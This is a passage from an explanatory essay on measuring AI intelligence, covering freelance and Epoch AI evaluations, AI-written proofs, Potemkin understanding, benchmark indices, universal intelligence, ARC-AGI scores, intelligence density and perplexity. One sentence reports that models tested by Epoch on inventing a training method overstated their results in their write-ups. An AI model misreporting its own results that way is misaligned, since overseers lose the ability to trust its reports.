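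Human judges compare the machine's finished product with a professional's, so the machine gains little from slang or a charming manner. A client's brief and files contain far more information than the few words that a complete lookup table could cover. The index doesn't show whether the agents succeeded through a few general methods or many narrow ones. With a score of 41.3%, the agents still did worse than the freelancer on most projects.

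Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a stricter test by trying models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmarks make models look better than they are at real jobs. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch therefore used tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models' work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each averaging 65% on the graders' list of requirements.

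In November the group reported on six models, including two newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

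These results look inconsistent with those from the freelance projects, where the best agent matched a professional two times in five. The difference may be that a freelancer gets a brief describing what the client wants, whereas Epoch's tasks require a worker to gather the context and decide what matters. Or Epoch's standard may be higher. Either way, a system can meet most of a job's requirements without once doing the whole job well enough, so an average score of 65% doesn't show whether it ever did.

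### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics gives much cleaner evidence. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

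determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

Larger grids follow the same pattern with more products. For a grid of 20 rows, each formula written out in full has 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 products, or about 2.4 × 10^18. The determinant has a well-known shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations, because so much cancels out. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that any method using only addition and multiplication takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

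Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Lean accepts each step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

This removes two of the worries about competent output. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so a lenient judge impressed by fluent writing can't explain the success. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem, but that is far less work than checking the proof. The model also can't have looked up the answer, because no proof existed in its training text or anywhere else.

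It also largely rules out luck and blind search. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each. That makes 10^100 possible sequences, more than any computer could try, and a real research proof is much longer. Something must have steered the system towards the few sequences worth trying.

The Lean certificate doesn't show what guided the work. When models began solving problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed the results as rapid search and recombination of existing techniques. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second point doesn't apply to VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the most important result of the year so far in his field. The first might still apply, but human mathematicians also combine existing techniques,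 so the objection needs an account of what recombination can't achieve.

A second result came from Physical Superintelligence, a start-up whose research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. *The Quantum Insider* reported in November 2026 that the system, which runs a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The model and its harness share credit for the result. Lean certified the proof, and Aaronson reports that human experts have worked through and understood it. The proof therefore contains ideas that people can follow, which one wouldn't expect if its steps had merely happened to pass the checker.

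Translating a known proof into a checkable form is different from finding a new proof. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 did this translation for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the model had the main ideas available and had to supply the missing detail. In the same announcement, Anthropic credits the new models with solving two open problems in black hole physics, which is closer to the case of VP ≠ VNP.

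In February, Chen and his co-authors left the superhuman tier out of their case. The proofs of late 2026 arguably begin to provide evidence for that tier, but they show great depth in only one area, where a system can check its own attempts automatically. A published proof also doesn't show how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve them does harm.

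The statement is about what happens to mathematics, so it doesn't settle whether the models understand their own proofs. But it does identify an inference that used to be safe. A person who solved a problem of this kind had nearly always come to understand the subject on the way, so the solution was good evidence of understanding. With a machine, the link between solving and understanding still has to be established.

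### Inventing a method and applying a definition

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested invention on a task with no proof checker. It asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems and compared the results with a recent human method that the models hadn't seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

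Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method from their training, so their results are much weaker evidence of invention. The test also shows how quickly a new problem becomes a familiar one. Even with that information, the two models didn't fully solve the task.

Surprisingly, AI systems can settle a question that complexity theorists couldn't answer for over forty years, yet fall far short of a recent piece of engineering. This may be partly because the systems weren't the same. It may also be partly because of feedback, since a proof attempt either passes the checker or fails at an identifiable step, while an experiment on a training method gives noisy results that someone has to interpret. If that is right, models are strongest where they can test their ideas easily and reliably, which is the kind of prediction that the idea of strange intelligence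 needs.

Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the orbit study, and two colleagues described a much simpler gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow a limited number of patterns, so a few well-chosen questions can catch nearly all of them. A person who can explain a concept correctly can usually apply it too. A model that misunderstands a concept in ways no human does may pass the same questions without understanding it. "Potemkin" refers to the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

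In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce an example or edit one. When they had to sort examples from non-examples, they made a little over half as many errors as they would have by guessing.

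The result is good evidence that a correct definition tells us less about a model's understanding than about a student's. It is weaker evidence that the models had no grasp of the concepts, since they applied them successfully more often than not. Millière and Rathkopf's distinction between performance and competence also matters here, because GPT-4o might have had the concept of a rhyme scheme but lacked the information to use it. Choosing a rhyme requires information about how words sound, which a model has to pick up from spelling and from what people write about pronunciation.

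Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used the same metaphor in 2015, calling image-recognition programs a Potemkin village because changes too small for people to see made them mislabel pictures. Four years later, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that human eyes miss, so the metaphor was partly misleading.

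The seven models in the 2025 study are now old, and current models may fail at a different rate. Epoch's grading in November 2026 suggests that the gap between producing work and judging it has not fully closed, but has changed form. GPT-4o correctly identified its own word as wrong, whereas the newer models ranked their own work above better human work.

### One number for many tests

With so many uneven results, it is tempting to combine them. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose method Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The index joins about 40 benchmarks together by giving each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In its simplest form, the relation is

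expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 should score about 12%, one with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 5 should score 95%. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best fits all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. (Where guessing earns some marks, the curve starts at that level instead of zero.)

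The published index uses larger numbers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Their successors roughly tie on the overall index, but Epoch's graders scored them 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

An average can also hide changes in scores on individual questions within a single benchmark. Reynolds describes a data set in which researchers added irrelevant text to the questions. In a typical comparison, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by an average of nearly seven points, because gains on some cancelled losses on others. Those scores would have changed much less for a model that relied only on the relevant information.

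The index assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, which Ho and his co-authors call an oversimplification, so it can't be evidence that models have a single underlying ability. How well the assumption fits the data might be evidence. Krakauer (2026) investigated this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using a method from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. In human data, the weighted average of test scores that best captures differences between people typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

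The figure is far higher for language models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with results on all five of his main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Some of this is because later models are better at everything, but after he adjusted for release date, the factor still accounted for 77%.

He also thinks that models are becoming more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He treats the decline as provisional because the later group contained just four models. After he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, which he reads as a sign of hidden trade-offs. But if five tests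 contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The two positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and writing code, are more informative.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued against a single scale partly because different abilities often correlate weakly, but among language models of this period the correlations were not weak, and one number ranks the models reasonably well. This doesn't show that the same number could place a human among them, because Krakauer's sample contained no humans, and a person's pattern of strengths may fit the scale badly.

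A strong general factor also doesn't show that a model has a general ability. Large libraries have more chemistry books and more poetry books than small ones, so the two counts would correlate almost perfectly across many libraries, even though no chemistry book depends on a poetry book. Similarly, a developer with more computing power and more text may improve a model at law, algebra and programming at once, even if the model handles each with separate machinery. Developers also train on much of the same internet material, as Krakauer points out, and they all aim at the same benchmarks.

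Psychologists have argued for a century about whether correlated test scores show that people have a general ability. Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916 that scores would correlate even without one, if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. Researchers can't easily remove part of a person's mind to see which scores fall, but they can remove part of a language model. Merullo and colleagues did this and found signs of a shared core for some kinds of reasoning, which more benchmark scores alone wouldn't have revealed.

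## Definitions of intelligence that do not rely on human judges

Psychologists who give people intelligence tests can assume that nobody built the test-takers to pass. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe, two computer scientists at Monash University in Australia, showed why that assumption matters. Their paper, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describes a program of about 960 lines of code that got roughly average scores on a range of IQ tests.

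The program searches each question for key words, such as "next" and "number", to identify its type, then follows a fixed procedure for that type. For a series of numbers, it checks a few patterns that test-writers often use, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. If a question asks for two letters that finish a word beginning "wi" and start a word ending in "nt", it tries the entries in a word list until it finds letters that fit ("se" gives "wise" and "sent").

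The program averaged 96 across twelve tests, with scores from 59 to 112.5. It had no procedure for puzzles about shapes, directions, codes or the odd one out. When it couldn't read a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing. They also retyped most of the questions in a format it could read, so they did some of the work themselves.

Hardly anyone would conclude that this program was as intelligent as an average person. Sanghi and Dowe's explanation is that giving an IQ test takes little intelligence, because the tester works through a fixed list of questions whatever the earlier answers were. A judge in Turing's game, by contrast, can follow up a suspicious reply. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of procedures for answering IQ questions. That assumption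 is safe for a person, or even an ape, but it was false for this program.

Several researchers have therefore looked for a definition of intelligence that works for any system. Some of the proposed definitions do not need a human judge, and some do not depend on skill at particular tasks. Others add a condition on the system's internal workings or leave out its behaviour altogether.

### Kolmogorov complexity

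Most of these proposals use Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity of a string of symbols, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. If the string instead records a trillion coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it.

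Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

Complexity gives a precise meaning to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter use the series 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, and its fifth is 58. On an IQ test, 58 is wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

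### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one, if winning brings a reward. They include every environment that a program could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1, so nobody has to pick the tasks. An agent's universal intelligence is then

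the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × the agent's expected total reward,

where *K* is the complexity of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent that expects simple patterns will therefore do better, on average, than one that expects complicated ones.

For example, an agent might face three environments, with *K* values invented for illustration. The first rewards it for always pressing the same button (*K* = 3), the second rewards it for alternating between two buttons (*K* = 5), and the third is chess (*K* = 10, although specifying chess would really take more than ten bits).

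| Agent | Same button (weight 1/8) | Alternating (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Learner that repeats whatever paid off | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.128 |
| Learner that also remembers its last move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.141 |

The chess program comes last by a wide margin. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

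Oddly, the last agent in the example would gain nearly thirteen times as much from improving from 0.9 to a perfect 1 at pressing the same button as from learning perfect chess. The full sum contains many more complex environments than simple ones, which partly makes up for the complex ones' small weights.

The formula uses expected reward because a good decision can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who repeatedly offers people a $10 note and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, so after a dozen rounds a sensible person keeps saying yes. The players don't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive, but only by luck, and would earn less reward in most environments.

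This definition uses no judge, but it also sets no condition on the agent's internal structure. A version of Block's machine that stored an action for every situation could therefore score extremely well. Because the whole sum is finite, nearly all of it comes from a limited number of environments and a limited number of steps in each, so a large enough finite table could come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

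Legg and Hutter discuss Block's example and accept the consequence. They write, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", because what matters to them is that it can solve a huge range of problems. That attitude is reasonable for engineers. But it makes universal intelligence a precise form of behaviourism, with rewards in place of sensible replies, so anyone who thinks Block's machine is stupid has the same reason to reject this definition.

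### The choice of a programming language

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Finding the shortest program that produces something requires knowing what all the shorter programs do. Some of them never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be useful even if nobody can apply it exactly. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although a real test can only look for some regularities. Similarly, testers could try an agent on a sample of simulated environments. They could also replace *K* with a computable version that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

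The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had already used a measure of this kind to grade letter puzzles by complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12. Its odd-numbered letters run backwards from "a" to "z", "y" and "x", and its even-numbered letters move forwards two places at a time, so the next letter is "g". People who took his test got plausible scores. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only observes a pattern and never acts on anything.

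The more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the machine that runs the programs the reference machine. Switching to a different reference machine raises any complexity value by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Those extra bits make no practical difference for a string of a trillion random bits, but they matter a great deal in a sum whose largest terms belong to the shortest programs.

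Suppose someone designs a language with a built-in command for chess, so that chess has a complexity of 2 instead of 10. Its weight rises to 1/4. The chess program then scores 0.25, well above the best learner's 0.141, although none of the agents has changed.

Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used a simple reference machine, but admitted that they had no elegant solution. But in 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine puts it close to the top of the scale. Such machines may be very contrived, but somebody has to decide which machines are natural, so the definition still depends on human judgment, though of programming languages rather than answers.

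### Learning quickly instead of performing well

François Chollet proposed a different remedy in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy as much skill as they want with more training data or more built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its technical details, his measure is the average over many tasks of

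(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Chen and his co-authors counted their fast and slow chess masters as equally able. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. A complete lookup table does very badly because its prior knowledge includes every answer. This is a clear advantage of Chollet's definition over universal intelligence.

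What a system started with is much harder to measure. Chollet's answer was a set of puzzles called ARC, which rely only on basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

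ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions. It has to experiment to learn what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

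### The ARC scores of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best model scored 0.51%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. (ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the tests.)

These scores depend heavily on the harness, the ordinary code around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

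| Model (release in autumn 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best result | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng and colleagues used a more elaborate harness, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this harness and 95.35% with it. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so at least some of the early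 failures came from the setup around the model.

GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 with the standard harness. The standard-harness run used maximum reasoning effort and scored 62.7%. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the test cost more, $48,000, because it took more moves to finish the games.

Much cheaper systems have also improved. In ARC Prize's annual competition, which requires entries to run without internet access on limited hardware, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours, and attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component. This finding is about how to build a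 system, but it fits the view that broad competence can have many causes.

Beckmann and Queloz accepted in 2025 that language models had trouble working out an unfamiliar rule on the spot. The leading systems now do this about as efficiently as people, at least in small games, and memorisation cannot easily explain it when the games are new. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Notes like these are better evidence of a method than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use them to choose its later moves.

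The ARC score doesn't measure everything in Chollet's formula. It counts the actions an agent takes in a game, but not the vast amount of text, and perhaps similar puzzles, used to train it. Two systems with the same score could have needed very different amounts of experience to learn that quickly. ARC Prize says its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, and it plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require new ideas. Replacing each test once machines pass it helps to find weaknesses, but no single score in the series can measure intelligence as Chollet defined it.

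### Requiring compressed knowledge

Universal intelligence and the ARC tests both judge a system by its behavior. *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek, 1997) proposed that a system should have to pass Turing's test and also meet a condition on what it contains. In a later wording quoted by Sanghi and Dowe, the system must have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain", which a lookup table lacks even if it converses well.

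Dowe's idea of compression comes from a theory called minimum message length. It says that the best explanation of some data is the one that minimises

length of the theory + length of the data when described with the help of the theory.

English past tenses illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Listing 5,000 past tenses at 40 bits each takes 200,000 bits. A rule about adding "-ed" might take 500 bits. If 200 verbs are irregular, each takes 13 bits to identify the verb and 40 to give its past tense, so the exceptions take 10,600 bits. With the rule, the total is 11,100 bits, about an eighteenth of the full list.

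The second term penalizes a theory for getting the data wrong. A theory that every verb forms its past tense by adding "-ed" would be shorter, but it would get "went" and "saw" wrong. The best description combines a general rule with stored exceptions, so a language model that does the same isn't necessarily failing to understand. Sanghi and Dowe connect this kind of compression with inductive learning, the ability to find general theories, which made Newton, Darwin and Einstein famous.

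The condition is easy to state for verbs, because anyone can write down the rule and count the exceptions. For a language model, an examiner would first have to find the part of the weights that represents a subject, and the same weights may represent many subjects. Shieber's condition that storage must not grow exponentially with the length of a conversation is easier to check, but it only separates compact methods from complete tables and doesn't measure how compact a method is.

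### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns compactness into a number called intelligence density:

density = log₂ *N* ÷ *C*.

*N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other. For a lookup table, *C* is the size of the table, and for a neural network it is the size of the weights. Paper, or any other working memory outside the system, doesn't count toward *C*.

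A table that stores the sum of any two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Each answer fits into 8 bits, so *C* is 80,000. In the examples, Choi counts one output for each pair of numbers, so log₂ *N* is about 13.3. The density is 13.3 ÷ 80,000, or 0.00017. Now suppose a 500-bit program adds numbers of any length by working through the digits and carrying.

| Numbers to add | Size of the table | Density of the table | Density of the program |
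|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 80,000 bits | 0.00017 | 0.027 |
| Up to 3 digits | 11 million bits | 0.0000018 | 0.040 |
| Up to 100 digits | more than 10^202 bits | practically zero | 1.3 |

(Many pairs have the same sum, so counting distinct answers would give lower figures. For long numbers it would roughly halve the program's density, but the program would still be far ahead.)

The table's density falls as the numbers get longer, while the program's rises without limit. Choi uses this difference to test whether a system knows a subject. The system *knows* it if the number of independent outputs can grow indefinitely while the system's description stays the same length, and merely *memorises* it if the description has to grow with the number of outputs. Choi calculates that a version of Block's machine covering 100-word conversations has a density of about 10^−400.

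Choi's middle category is systems that compute without knowing. An electronic circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers needs roughly twice as many parts to add 64-bit numbers, so its density stays about constant. The circuit and the 500-bit program give the same answer to every sum the circuit can handle, but Choi says that only the program knows addition. This makes Choi's definition a mathematical version of what Block calls psychologism.

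The program ranks above the table because one short rule replaces a vast number of entries. That ranking seems right, and the reason for it is close to what Block found missing in his machine. Other rankings are much harder to believe. Choi assigns a density of 0.25 to a single logic gate, which has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits to describe, so each of its outputs would have to carry 4 trillion bits of information to match the gate. At one bit per character, each output would be as long as four million books of a million characters. The gate therefore has a higher density than the model for any reply that a person would read.

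Choi answers that a low density comes with breadth and that only the trend matters. But the trend just sorts systems into two classes, and it puts the adding program in the same class as a human brain.

The trend can also be too easy to satisfy. A 50-bit program that repeats whatever someone types produces unrelated outputs from unrelated inputs, with no limit to their number, so it counts as knowing the task of copying. For two 100-digit numbers, its density is about 13, ten times that of the program that adds them. Yet the variety in its output comes almost entirely from whoever is typing, as it did from the grandmasters in Jones's case. Intelligence density is a good way to detect memorisation, but it can't rank anything else without some account of how much a task demands.

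It doesn't ignore behaviour either. Someone has to decide which outputs are correct, and Choi limits the argument to subjects where that is possible.

### Bennett's case against compression

Dowe, Hájek and Choi take compression as a sign of intelligence because short theories tend to work on new cases. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett challenged this reasoning in a 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. He proved that, in his formal model of learning, choosing the shortest hypothesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of handling new cases.

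He proposes instead choosing the weakest hypothesis, the one that gets the known cases right while ruling out as little else as possible. Weakness depends on what a hypothesis allows, not on its length in symbols. In experiments on binary arithmetic, hypotheses chosen for weakness generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of those chosen for shortness.

The proof relies on the fact that a description's length depends on the vocabulary, but whether it predicts correctly doesn't. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than a definition of Goodman's "grue". A language with basic words for "grue" and for its opposite, blue first and green later, would need a long definition of "green". The emeralds will be the same colour next year whichever language we use. This is the earlier objection about reference machines, which Bennett applies to the whole idea that shortness explains success.

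His proof assumes that all tasks in his model are equally likely. Legg and Hutter explicitly reject that assumption for their own measure, which gives simple environments more weight. They use this weighting to answer a mathematical result which implies that no method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all problems. So the disagreement is partly about what the world is like. A preference for short theories will help if the world has many regularities that are simple in the language we happen to use.

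In 2024, Bennett proposed an explanation for why short theories so often work. Creatures and machines have limited space, so it is efficient for them to store the most versatile rules in short forms. Simplicity and success then go together, but versatility causes the success. If he is right, finding a compact rule in a network is still encouraging, as it was in the network that learned clock addition, but counting the rule's bits measures only an effect of its versatility.

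### Checking a measure that ignores output

Researchers have also scored networks from their weights alone, without giving them any input. In 2021, Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney did this for hundreds of published networks. The weights of each layer form a grid of numbers that stretches the layer's inputs by different amounts in different directions. They measured how those amounts were distributed, including how quickly the very large ones became rare. Some of these statistics closely tracked the networks' accuracy and could separate well-trained networks from badly trained ones.

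Nobody had to judge an answer to produce these scores. But to check whether the scores meant anything, Martin and colleagues compared them with the accuracy figures reported by the networks' developers. If the two had disagreed, the researchers would have blamed the new statistics, not the accuracy figures.

Psychologists have the same difficulty in a milder form. Legg and Hutter note that IQ tests for children are credible partly because they predict school performance. For animals, it isn't clear what a test should predict. They remark that bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth if the test were meant to predict survival or number of offspring.

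One could instead check a measure against clear cases, as Choi does when the measure ranks a lookup table below an algorithm. This also relies on human judgement, but of mechanisms instead of answers. People agree about simple cases like the lookup table, but they disagree about mixtures of rules and shortcuts like the one that added 36 and 59, which is where a measure would be most useful.

Choi compares intelligence density to temperature. The first thermometers had to roughly match people's sense of hot and cold, or nobody would have believed them. Later, people trusted thermometers over their own skin because different thermometers gave matching readings and those readings fitted into physical laws. A measure of internal structure might earn the same trust if it predicted things that ordinary tests missed.

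The small networks that learned clock arithmetic show how such a prediction could work. A good internal measure would have scored them low while they were only memorising and high once they had a general method, although their results on the training problems hardly changed. In Nanda's network, a measure of the circular structure could have predicted the improvement on new sums.

Even then, researchers could confirm the warning only by seeing the network go on to solve new problems. They would still be checking the measure against output, but later output, on inputs the network hadn't seen. If a system scored highest on a measure but failed at every new task, hardly anyone would conclude that the system was intelligent and the tasks were at fault.

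## Prediction error as a measure: the perplexity proposal of 2026

Language models are pretrained to predict text, and developers already test them by keeping some text out of the training data and recording how badly the model predicts it. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies adopt this score as a common measure, which they could use to agree on limits to the pace of development. His case depends on his view that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from something much simpler, "training a compressor" on a very large body of data.

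### Scoring a prediction

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the perplexity calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Each token in the text gets a probability this way, based on the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

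Here are invented probabilities for two models, with each word counted as one token.

| Next word | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 4% | 3.22 | 8% | 2.53 |
| **Average loss** | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |
| **Perplexity** | | 10 | | 5 |

A perplexity of 10 means that model A predicted as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Model B gave every correct word twice the probability that model A did, which halves the perplexity. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave "chocolate" a one-in-a-million chance would have a loss of 13.8 on that word, and one that gave it a probability of zero would have an infinite loss.

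### Why better prediction is better compression

A good predictor can also shorten a message. The standard technique is arithmetic coding, which works like this when the sender and the receiver have the same model:

1. The sender takes the line from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible next word, each as long as the word's probability.
2. The sender keeps the segment for the actual word and divides it in the same way for the word after that.
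3. At the end of the text, the sender transmits a binary number that picks out the last segment. The receiver repeats the divisions and reads off the words.

With model A, the last segment has a length of 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.001, so identifying it takes about ten bits. With model B, the length is 0.008, so it takes about seven. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) connects this to a theorem Claude Shannon published in 1948, which gives the minimum average number of bits needed to encode text without loss. Only a model that gives every continuation its true probability can reach that minimum. Conversely, a compressor that uses a short code for a text in effect assigns that text a high probability.

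The loss does not include the size of the model's weights, which can fill terabytes, whereas Dowe's minimum message length would. Leaving it out would make the test unfair if the test used the training text, because a program that had stored that text could reproduce it with almost no loss. Stored text helps much less in predicting new text, so low loss on text that really is new is evidence against simple memorisation, for the same reason that correct answers to new exam questions are.

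### Mahoney's alternative to the Turing test

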